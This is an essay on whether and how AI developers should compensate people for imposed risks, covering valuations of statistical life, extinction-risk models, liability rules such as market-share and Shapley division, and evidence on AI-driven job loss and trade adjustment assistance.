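In a 1980 essay, "On Making Life and Death Decisions", reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard calculated how the payment a person would demand grows with the risk of death. In his main example, a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year, in the dollars of the time, is offered money to swallow a black pill that may kill him at once. For a 1-in-10,000 chance of death he wants $243, which implies a value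 of $2.43 million per life. His price stays roughly proportional to the risk until about 1%, then climbs more steeply. Above 10.3%, which is less than the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette, no sum is enough.

Howard also imagines a white pill that removes a danger the man already faces. Even to escape certain death, the man could pay at most $363,000, which is all he could raise by giving up all his future spending beyond bare survival. Yet he would refuse any finite offer for his life.

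A person would want more money to accept a large risk because each extra dollar does less for him as he gets richer, and because the greater the risk of death, the less likely he is to live to spend it. Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, conclude that there is no unique value per life saved, since people's willingness to pay depends on how much danger they were already in.

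People also differ in how much money they would want for the same risk. When Howard tried the method on his students, some put their value for small risks at $1 million and others at $50 million. At those values, a 1% risk calls for $10,000 and $500,000 respectively, so a flat payment of $100,000 would give the first group ten times its price and the second group a fifth of its price.

Howard thought that only the person at risk, or an agent she had chosen, could ethically use his method to set a price on the risk. He proposed that a court could forbid a risk if its dollar cost to the person exposed was more than about a thousandth of average yearly income, unless she had sold her consent. If American output per head is used as the measure of income, the limit is $85, or a risk of death of about 1 in 118,000 at $10 million a life. A 1% risk is more than a thousand times that limit.

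### A risk that no payment can offset

A short formula shows why the price can become infinite. Give death a value of 0 and a person's life without the project a value of 1. Call the best life that money could buy her *b*, and the chance that the project kills her *p*. If she takes the bet with the largest possible payment, she gets *b* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so the bet is worth (1 − *p*)*b* to her. It is acceptable only if

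(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ 1, which means *p* ≤ 1 − 1/*b*.

If money could make her life at most 25% better, *b* is 1.25 and the highest risk that money can offset is 20%. At a risk of 21%, even the best life money can buy brings the value of the bet to only 0.99, so no payment is large enough. To offset Amodei's 10% risk, money would have to be able to improve her life by at least 11%, and to offset his 25%, by at least a third.

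The result holds only if there is a ceiling on how good money can make a life. Without one, *b* has no upper bound, the limit approaches 100% as *b* grows, and a large enough fortune would justify almost any gamble.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) shows how much depends on whether the value of life has a ceiling as consumption rises. He starts from a value of about $250,000 for a year of an average American's life, or six times what that American consumes in a year. In one version of his model, there is no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life. In another, each doubling closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling. In this second version, an average American life now rates 6 and the ceiling is 7. The ratio of the ceiling to the current value, *b*, is therefore 7/6, and no amount of money could compensate for a risk above about 14.3%.

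The table uses that second version to show how much more a person would have to consume every year, for life, to make up for a single risk of death. The middle column assumes the price stays proportional to the risk.

| Risk of death | Extra consumption if the price were proportional | Extra consumption actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 4,200% |
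| 15% | 90% | No amount is enough |

The simple sum is nearly right at 1%, less than a third of what is needed at 10%, and meaningless at 15%.

Jones's own limits are lower still. He assumes that Americans would grow about 2% richer every year without advanced AI, so they would have gained part of what the developer offers anyway. He finds that AI that raised growth to 10% a year would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 4.9%, and that even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%.

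A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, objects that these low limits follow from assuming that enormously good futures are not worth much more than ordinary ones. This is a fair description of the mathematics, which cannot prove that the value of a future has a ceiling. But Jones finds that without a ceiling, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result he calls unappealing. Few people who already have $10 million would play Russian roulette for a billion, which suggests that extra money, at least, eventually adds little to a person's well-being.

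Extra years of life can make up for a larger risk than extra money can, because life is what the gamble puts at stake. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk in Jones's 10% growth case rises from 4.9% to 29%. Bostrom's break-even figure of 97% comes from the same formula, with 1,400 years of life in place of 40, which makes *b* equal to 35. If the girl in Azerbaijan faces a 15% risk, perhaps no dividend could compensate her, but a guaranteed share in the medicine might.

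### Paying to reduce the risk first

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high. Jones admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody thinks 4% was exactly the right amount.

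His model has a typical person divide her income between consumption and safety for some years, after which the danger either kills everybody or passes. Spending lowers the risk, but each dollar does less than the one before, and part of the risk remains whatever anyone spends. He counts only the lives of people already alive. Since nobody knows the right inputs, he runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

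| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending on safety | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's whole GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger strikes or passes | 10 | 5–20 |

With the central values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the average is 8.1%. Optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP a year in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. If the simulations allow for a risk as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

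These percentages look too high given Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, yet he values eliminating the removable half of the risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model seems to compare the value of a person's remaining life with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years are counted, optimal spending in the central case is zero at a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk. Optimal spending would also fall to zero in many of the simulations that support spending 1% of GDP. The paper's case for heavy spending is therefore strong if Amodei is right about the danger, but much weaker if the risk is 1% or less.

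If a life is valued at $10 million, $1,000 is worth the same to an American as a 1-in-10,000 cut in her chance of dying. So if spending a year of Sanders's dividends on safety instead would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, she should be indifferent between the cheque and the spending. If it would lower the risk any further, she should give up the cheque. A reduction of that size is not a demanding target, though nobody knows what a billion dollars of safety research would achieve, let alone the $350 billion that the dividend would cost.

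Prevention also makes compensation cheaper. In the consumption table above, cutting a 10% risk to 5% reduces the increase a person needs from 200% to 46%. Cutting a 15% risk to 10% reduces the debt from one that nobody could pay to one that a very rich company conceivably could. Where the risk is above the limit, money is useful only for reducing it, so it makes sense to pay for prevention first and then compensate people for the remaining risk.

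Some danger would remain, and the 0.67% risk in Jones's central case would still call for $67,000 a person by the simple calculation. There is also a reason to keep paying compensation once further prevention is no longer worth its cost. Safety research uses engineers and computers that could have done something else, whereas a dividend moves money from shareholders to other people, who can still spend it.

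Jones's typical person pays for her own protection, but anyone who thinks developers owe people for the risk will say the developers should pay. Jones does point out that AI companies impose large costs on others. He suggests further study of a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, with the revenue spent on safety research.

### What the figures leave out

People in poor countries pay less to avoid danger because they have less money. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the value of a statistical life at $2.7 million worldwide and about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries. For individual countries, it recommends scaling the value in proportion to income. Compensation for a 1% risk of death would then be $85,000 per person in the United States and about $10,000 in a typical poorer country. Paying everyone at the world average would cost about $216 trillion,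 or nearly two years of world output, assuming annual output of $120 trillion. Paying everyone at the American value would cost $680 trillion.

A developer could defend the lower figure on the grounds that $10,000 buys more in an Azerbaijani village than in San Francisco, and may well improve a life more there. The OECD recommends scaling by income even for most policies that affect several countries. But it accepts that a single value may be appropriate when countries act together or share a danger such as climate change, and everyone shares the danger of extinction. Hayenhjelm objects that scaling by income makes poor people cheap to wrong, and the curve behind the table of consumption also gives implausible results at low incomes. It rates a life on $8,000 a year at only 2 out of 7, which implies that a developer could impose a 71% risk of death in return for enough money. Below about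 $5,700, it rates life as no better than death, which is absurd. The curve fits average Americans and is unsuitable for pricing the lives of the poor.

The probability is a bigger source of error than the value of a life. Estimates of that value differ by a factor of two or so within the United States, while serious people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Uncertainty does not entitle a developer to settle on a low figure just because nobody can prove a higher one. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. Someone who trusts them all equally should use the average, about 2.1%, and want about $209,000, although nine of the ten estimates imply only $10,000.

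All of these sums also count only what living people would want for themselves. Extinction would deprive everyone who might have been born later of a life, and these people cannot answer a survey or turn down a dangerous job. When Jones gives weight to just one future generation, as large as the current population, recommended spending in his central case rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. That figure has the same flaw as the others, but the increase is in the right direction, because protecting more lives is worth more money.

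Caring about the future does not necessarily make people more cautious about AI. In Jones's 2023 paper, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the distant future is given more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer.

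## Who has a claim, against whom, and for what share

If exposure to a risk of extinction creates a claim, nearly everyone alive has one, wherever they live. A $100 billion fund shared equally among 8.2 billion people would pay each of them about $12. If it paid only the 340 million Americans, each would get about $294. Paying everyone in the world that much would cost about $2.4 trillion.

A developer that imposes a danger on everyone isn't justified in compensating only Americans for it. If a factory beside a border sends fumes into two countries, paying its neighbours at home doesn't compensate the people on the far side. National funds are usually defended on the ground that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. That may justify Congress in spending American taxes on Americans, as Sanders's bill would do with the fund's dividends, but it doesn't limit whom a developer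 should compensate. If everyone exposed to the danger is owed compensation, the American's $294 includes about $12 for her own exposure and $282 that should have gone to other people.

If finding and paying each person took $3 of their $12 share, a quarter of the fund would go on administration. The fund could instead give Azerbaijan about $120 million for its roughly ten million people, perhaps to spend on clinics, but the girl would then depend on her government to spend it well.

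Courts have sometimes refused private claims over a danger because everybody shares it. *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* explains that under the old law of nuisance, a person could sue only over a special injury that the rest of the community did not share. Otherwise it was up to a public official to act. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), a case brought by victims of handgun shootings and their relatives, the New York Court of Appeals expressed a similar worry about liability to "an indeterminate class of persons". These are good reasons not to let 8.2 billion people file lawsuits, but much weaker reasons to oppose a public fund, which could pay everyone without a trial.

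### People who invest in, work for or use AI

An engineer who joins OpenAI believing that its work might kill her has accepted a risk that the girl in Azerbaijan never accepted. She is also paid for that work and helps create the risk, so her claim against OpenAI is weak. But she hasn't accepted the risk from Anthropic's work, and her consent doesn't bind her children. Workers' compensation is also a reason not to dismiss her claim against OpenAI entirely, since it pays people injured at work even if they knew the job was dangerous.

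Someone who reads Anthropic's prospectus and buys $10,000 of its shares is in a similar position. A teacher whose pension fund buys the same shares is not, because she may not know she owns them.

Using a chatbot is poor evidence of consent to the risk of extinction, because a student who gives up ChatGPT faces the same risk as before. A developer might still want to deduct the chatbot's benefit to her from her compensation. That benefit comes to nearly $1,500 a year for the average user in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The deduction would be fair only if she could not have had the chatbot without the dangerous system. The developer would struggle to show that, since chatbots already exist without superintelligence.

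Some people also have a claim for what they contributed. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives, as one reason for sharing AI profits, that it would pay people for the labour and creativity on which AI depends. A novelist whose books helped to train a model could claim for both contribution and exposure to risk. The girl has written nothing, but that doesn't reduce her claim for exposure.

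Participation matters more when someone claims for harm, because courts often reduce compensation if the victim was partly to blame. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000, while under the older rule of contributory negligence she recovers nothing.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in AI cases, including a fake kidnapping that relied on a voice cloned from TikTok videos. Of these jurors, 36% put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of its share moved to the victim or to the person using the AI. Victims could therefore lose money when jurors have to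 reassign the AI's share of the blame.

### People not yet born

Bostrom and colleagues would give a share to everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence "or who could be negatively affected by it". This group could include the girl's future brother and people born long after both of them.

Claims by people not yet born face the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Building superintelligence would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Suppose a developer launches a system in 2030 that leaves the world poorer and more repressive, and a man born in 2060 demands compensation. The developer replies that if it had waited, his parents would never have met and he would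 not exist. As long as his life is worth living, the launch has not made him worse off, so there is no loss to compensate.

This reply protects the developer only from claims over what it did before he was conceived. If it releases a faulty system in 2080 and the system injures him, he has an ordinary claim. Courts have also heard claims from people injured in the womb. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Supreme Court of California, 1980), Judith Sindell alleged that her mother's use of DES, a drug that was supposed to prevent miscarriage, had caused her to develop a tumour. Her mother was already pregnant with her when she took it, so without the drug Sindell would have been the same person in better health. If DES had saved the pregnancy, the manufacturers could have said that she owed them her life, but she alleged that the drug didn't work.

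For people whose existence depends on the launch, Parfit looked for a reason that doesn't require a victim. He thought it is worse if the people who come to exist have worse lives than others would have had in their place. This gives a developer a strong reason not to leave a bad world behind, but it doesn't entitle the man born in 2060 to compensation. Money for later generations is therefore easier to justify as an endowment, or as spending on safety, than as compensation. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to a decent start in life could still say that the developer wronged this man. The amount he is owed would then depend on the life he was entitled to, since he would otherwise not have existed.

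A fund that pays per head also needs a date for counting recipients. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds, if some of them deserved a vote, could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. They could drain a fund the same way. Counting only those who exist when the danger begins would prevent this, but it would exclude the girl's brother if he were born a day later, even though he would live through the rest of the danger.

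### Developers, suppliers and governments

It is also hard to settle who should pay. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard et al., 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace the relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud providers, developers, investors, businesses that deploy AI, and public bodies that support, regulate and buy it. Many have several roles. Some cloud providers, for example, also train models.

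Developers have the strongest duty to pay for the risk of extinction, because they decide how powerful to make a system and whether to stop. Responsibility for everyday harm is more divided. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while the businesses that adapt the models are often less technically capable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that liability should shift from the developer toward a business that removes a model's safeguards. A clinic that removed them would owe most of the compensation to a patient whom its chatbot misled. It would owe almost nothing for the risk of extinction, because it contributes little to that risk beyond its subscription fees.

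Chip makers and cloud providers supply what every developer needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components strictly liable. But a chip that helps train a dangerous model is probably not defective. In a suit against gun makers, the New York Court of Appeals remarked that if there was a problem with the handguns, it was "that they work too well". The court ruled for the gun makers, but suggested that a maker might be liable if it knowingly supplied dealers who regularly sold to traffickers. By the same reasoning, a chip maker would owe little for an ordinary sale and much more for supplying a developer it knew to be reckless. If payment should depend on profit instead of risk, chip makers may owe as much as developers, since they could collect much of the windfall.

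Investors finance the risk and hope to profit from it. A charge on a developer lowers the value of its shares, so a separate charge on its current shareholders would make them pay twice. But an early investor who has sold her shares at a large profit would pay nothing unless she were charged directly.

Governments add to the risk when they subsidise a race to build AI or refuse to regulate it. But when the US government compensates Americans out of taxes, it mostly moves money among people who all bore the risk. It has a better reason to pay the girl, who had no vote on its policies. Developers should still pay first. Governments should cover what developers cannot pay, and contribute more if they approved the risk themselves.

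### Dividing the bill among firms

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect all her compensation from any one of the firms at fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% to blame, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim gets $1,000 if the poor defendant can pay nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Colorado's 2026 AI law requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, but only in certain discrimination cases.

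These rules are little help if nobody knows which firm caused the injury. About 200 companies had made DES, and the daughters fell ill years after their mothers took it. Sindell's lawyers pointed to an earlier case in which two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court had held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot had missed. The Supreme Court of California thought it would be unfair to apply this rule to the five drug companies in Sindell's case, since perhaps none of them had made the pills that injured her.

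The court chose market-share liability. If the victim sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a part of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it did not make the pills in question. A company with 4% of the market pays 4% of each award, so over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it caused. A dissenting judge objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the victim's injury.

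In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals went further and based each company's liability on the risk it had created for the public at large. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that the victim's mother had taken another company's pills. The decision comes close to charging firms for imposing a risk, though only injured people could collect.

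Market shares are a fair measure of liability only if every firm's product is equally dangerous, as DES was. The New York court refused to use market shares for handguns because the makers' sales practices differed. Rostron (2004) argues in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that courts should instead adjust the shares for each product's danger, using test results or expert evidence.

Suppose three firms sell medical chatbots that do $100 million of damage, and the victims cannot show whose chatbot misled them:

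| Firm | Market share | Serious errors per million uses | Bill by market share | Bill by contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 1 | $60 million | $25 million |
| Birch | 30% | 2 | $30 million | $25 million |
| Cedar | 10% | 12 | $10 million | $50 million |

To divide the compensation in proportion to the risk each firm contributed, a court multiplies each firm's market share by its error rate. This gives 60 for Alder, 60 for Birch and 120 for Cedar, so Cedar owes half.

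If Cedar halves its error rate, the total damage falls to $75 million. Under division by risk, Cedar's bill falls from $50 million to $25 million, so it saves as much as the harm it prevented. Under division by market share, its bill falls only from $10 million to $7.5 million, which gives it little reason to improve. Division by risk has a weakness if Cedar can't pay its share. If it owes the original $50 million but has only $20 million, the victims lose $30 million unless Alder and Birch are jointly liable.

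Market share is a poor measure of how much catastrophic risk a firm creates, because a firm with no customers might be training the most dangerous system. Each firm's contribution to the risk is a better basis for dividing payment, but racing makes it harder to calculate. Suppose a careful developer would create a 1% risk on its own and a reckless one a 3% risk, but together they race and create an 8% risk. The careful developer adds 5 percentage points to the risk the reckless one would create alone, and the reckless one adds 7 to the careful one's. If each paid for what it adds, they would pay for 12 points when the risk is only 8. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method averages what each party adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second. The careful developer would then pay for 3 points and the reckless one for 5, or $37.5 billion and $62.5 billion of a $100 billion fund.

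Nobody can measure such risks precisely, so a regulator would have to rely on rough evidence, such as safety tests and the computing power each firm uses. The firms would hold most of this evidence. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to American law on cleaning up polluted sites as a model for AI harms, with each contributor liable for a share unless it can show otherwise. This rule would give a careful developer a good reason to open its records.

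### Dividing the fund among people

An example with two thousand hospital patients illustrates the main ways to divide a fund, in this case one of $1.1 million. Half of the patients use a hospital that relies heavily on AI agents, where each has a 10% chance of injury from an AI error. The other half use an older hospital, where the chance is 1%.

Dividing the fund equally pays each patient $550 and requires only a list of names. Dividing it by exposure pays $1,000 to each patient at the automated hospital and $100 to each of the others, but someone must first estimate the risks. If the fund pays only the injured, it will have about 110 claims and can pay about $10,000 on each. It then doesn't need to estimate the risks, but it must establish who was injured and whether AI caused the injury.

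Those who want to compensate people for imposed risk favour dividing the money according to how much risk each person bears. For the risk of extinction, this means equal payments, since everyone faces the same chance of death, unless the fund also counts the years people stand to lose. Someone with 60 years left to live would then receive six times as much as someone with 10.

Defenders of liability would pay only the injured. Writers who treat sharing as a condition of fair risk-taking have reason to pay everyone and give the injured more, because everyone must gain from the arrangement and it would be callous to leave a badly injured patient with $550. People who think no payment can make a catastrophic gamble acceptable can accept the money only as repair, so they would also pay the injured first and might spend the rest on prevention. Those who deny that developers owe any special payment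 would give priority to people in need, whatever the cause, including workers who had lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

A fund can also collect money by one rule and pay it out by another. Rostron mentions a "contingent injury fund" for radiation that the law professor Samuel Estep proposed in 1960. Anyone who released radiation would pay in according to how much it increased other people's chances of disease, and the fund would pay those who later fell ill. A similar fund for AI would charge reckless developers more, even in years when nobody was hurt, and save the money for people who needed it. The girl would receive nothing if she came to no harm, though McCarthy would count a reliable promise to cover her injuries as payment for the risk.

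### Whether accepting a share gives up later claims

Suppose the girl accepts her $12, and five years later a faulty AI system injures her at a cost of $20,000. Whether she can still claim for the injury depends on what the $12 was for.

If the $12 was the full price of the risk, the developer has already compensated the girl, just as the factory compensated the neighbour who accepted $500. If the factory also had to pay $500,000 to each neighbour it injured, it would spend an average of $1,000 per neighbour to cover an expected loss of $500. But $12 covers the girl's expected loss from a $20,000 injury only if her chance of that injury was at most 6 in 10,000. If her chance was 1%, her expected loss was $200, and the $12 covered 6% of it. In that case, a court should let her claim and deduct the $12 she has already received.

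If the $12 was her share of the benefits of AI, or a dividend on humanity's collective knowledge, it did not compensate her for an injury, and she should keep her whole claim. Similarly, an airline's shareholder can collect dividends and still sue if she is hurt in one of its crashes. Defenders of liability would treat the $12 as an advance on compensation for harm and deduct it from what she is owed. Writers who treat sharing as a condition of fair risk-taking should oppose a waiver of her claim, because an injured person could reasonably reject a rule that left her with only a dividend.

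Someone paid in full for a risk has still accepted only the risk that the developer described. If the developer told people the danger was 1% while privately believing it was 10%, they never agreed to the additional risk. The girl is too young to sign away her claim. When an adult needs the $12 for food, her signature is weak evidence that she accepted the risk.

Waivers would also make developers less careful, since they wouldn't have to pay for injuring people who had signed. It would usually be better to let people keep their claims and pay them less in advance. A neighbour with a reliable right to $500,000 after an injury needs much less than $500 beforehand, perhaps only enough to make up for the worry. A developer shouldn't get the same discount for the risk of extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards.

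## Job loss and social harm as imposed risks

Profit-sharing suits job loss much better than extinction because an insurance clerk who loses her job to AI is still alive to use the payments, and most of her loss is financial. Suppose she earns $52,000 a year, spends six months out of work and then takes a job that pays 20% less. Over ten years she loses $26,000 while unemployed and another $98,800 in lower pay. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), one reason for such long-term losses is that some of what an experienced worker knows, such as her old employer's products and procedures, is worth less to a new employer.

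If an AI system replaces clerks across the country, its developer may grow rich from the same contracts that put them out of work, and those profits could be used to compensate them.

### Harm through prices

But it is doubtful that anyone has wronged the clerk. A grocer who loses his customers to a cheaper supermarket has no claim against it, and most people think he shouldn't. If taking someone's work by offering something better or cheaper doesn't wrong her, then exposing her to the risk of losing it creates no debt. The debt premise would then fail for job loss even if it holds for death.

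Economists make a similar distinction between direct injury and harm through prices, which they call a pecuniary externality. A factory whose smoke dirties a laundry's clean sheets injures the laundry directly, and nobody gains from the dirt. If a rival laundry cuts its price from $10 a load to $6, the first laundry has to match it and loses $4 a load, which its customers save. Economists therefore usually favour charging for the smoke but not for the price cut, since charging for price cuts would discourage people from finding cheaper ways to do things.

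The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Suppose an insurer spends $5.2 million a year on 100 clerks, each earning $52,000, and an AI system can do their work for $1.2 million. The insurer, its customers and the developer share a gain of $4 million a year. If every clerk finds a new job paying $41,600, the clerks together lose $1.04 million a year. The winners could compensate the clerks in full and keep $2.96 million, so the change passes the test.

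If none of the clerks finds other work, they lose $5.2 million, which is more than the winners gain, and the change fails the economists' test unless the clerks value their free time highly. Gains and losses balance if each clerk finds a new job paying $12,000 a year. So even by the economists' own test, replacing workers is an improvement only if they have something else worth doing. The insurer would buy the system whether or not the clerks find work, because its own costs fall by the same amount.

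Passing the test also doesn't show that the winners owe nothing, only that they can afford to pay. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that Kaldor, writing about lower tariffs in 1939, noted that a government could tax those who gained and compensate those who lost. The clerks may reasonably ask why people who would still be $2.96 million ahead after compensating them should pay them nothing, especially as a dollar probably matters more to an unemployed clerk than to a shareholder.

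### When competition stops being ordinary

The best defence of leaving job losses uncompensated is that nearly everyone gains from the practice over a lifetime. A clerk, for example, benefits from cheap clothes that put seamstresses out of work, and she has never compensated them. Hansson describes a similar exchange of risks, in which a driver accepts the risk from other people's cars in return for driving her own.

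The exchange works less well as the losses get larger. If AI replaces one worker in fifty, the other forty-nine get cheaper insurance, and the displaced clerk can look for another job while most people still have theirs. If AI replaces most workers, many people will lose more in wages than they ever gain as customers, and they will all be looking for work at once.

Speed matters for a similar reason. Suppose 3% of clerks retire or change careers each year. Employers could then halve the number of clerks over about 23 years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. If they halved it in three years, only about 9 of every 100 clerks would retire or change careers in that time, and employers would have to dismiss about 41 others.

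People also depend on their wages more than a shop depends on any one customer. Leibenluft points out that many Americans get their health insurance through their jobs, so losing a job harms them more than it would in a country with universal coverage. A clerk can insure her house against fire, but she can't buy private insurance against her occupation becoming obsolete.

These are good reasons to help the clerk, but weaker reasons to say that the developer wronged her, because the developer didn't arrange society so that people must live by selling their labour. Her claim is better understood as a claim against a society that gets richer by adopting AI. That society can reasonably raise the money to help her from a windfall, since much of the gain will be in the windfall.

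How much weight to give the scale of job loss depends on forecasts, and economists disagree about them. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is fairly confident that AI will not cause lasting unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse. He expects a long series of disruptions over years and probably decades, some quick and very unpleasant for the people involved. If he is right, AI will look more like the ordinary competition we already tolerate, but this will not reduce the harm to a clerk caught in one of the quick disruptions.

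### What the employment data show

The clearest signs of job loss so far are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked payrolls through June 2026 at a fixed group of American firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

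Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and some of it began to appear before ChatGPT.

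Two other American studies reach similar conclusions. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), Orr, Tucker and Warren judged each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its recent graduates had taken. For new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Kaymak found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, though they aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster than before.

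The best evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

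The Danish data seriously weaken the case that AI caused the American gap, but they stop two years ago, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. Comparing workplaces would also miss any effect that hit all of them alike. For example, a firm without chatbots might have stopped hiring juniors because it expected to need fewer of them soon.

A more recent test also found little effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment among new graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. It didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure didn't rise significantly either.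 The survey includes far fewer young graduates than a payroll database, so it could miss a modest effect.

A fall in juniors' share of jobs does not necessarily mean that juniors are worse off. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied 154 million employment records in 41 countries. When a parent company adopted AI, juniors' share of the workforce at its foreign affiliates fell, mainly because the affiliates hired more senior staff.

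Together, these studies make it unlikely that AI has yet caused large job losses across the economy, but it remains fairly likely that AI has made some first jobs harder to get. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. If AI accounts for much of it, most of the people harmed were not dismissed from a job.

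### Sixty years of compensating workers for imports

The United States has already tried to compensate people for harm caused by changes in market prices. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and argued that workers hurt by foreign competition should not bear the full cost. In the program's first six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none, because Congress had written strict rules and the tariff commission interpreted them even more strictly.

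Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% over the next two years after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. The harm imports did to workers hadn't fallen nearly as much, so a worker's chances depended heavily on who was in office.

A group of laid-off workers, or their union, employer or state agency, had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023) describes the benefits available if the petition succeeded. The government paid for training and gave trainees an income after their unemployment benefit ran out, for up to 130 weeks in all. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job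 could instead receive half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If the clerk in the opening example were old enough, she would receive the full $10,000, about a tenth of the pay she loses in her new job.

Few participants used all the benefits available. In 2021, 95% received help with finding work, 51% received training, and 11% received the wage supplement. Fewer than 1% took an allowance for job-hunting or moving.

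Researchers long thought the scheme did little good. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let it expire, cites four evaluations that found it failed to improve participants' employment, the latest being *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* by Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012). But such evaluations compare participants with similar workers outside the scheme, and someone who expects a good job next month is unlikely to sign up for a year of training. Participants may therefore have had worse prospects from the start.

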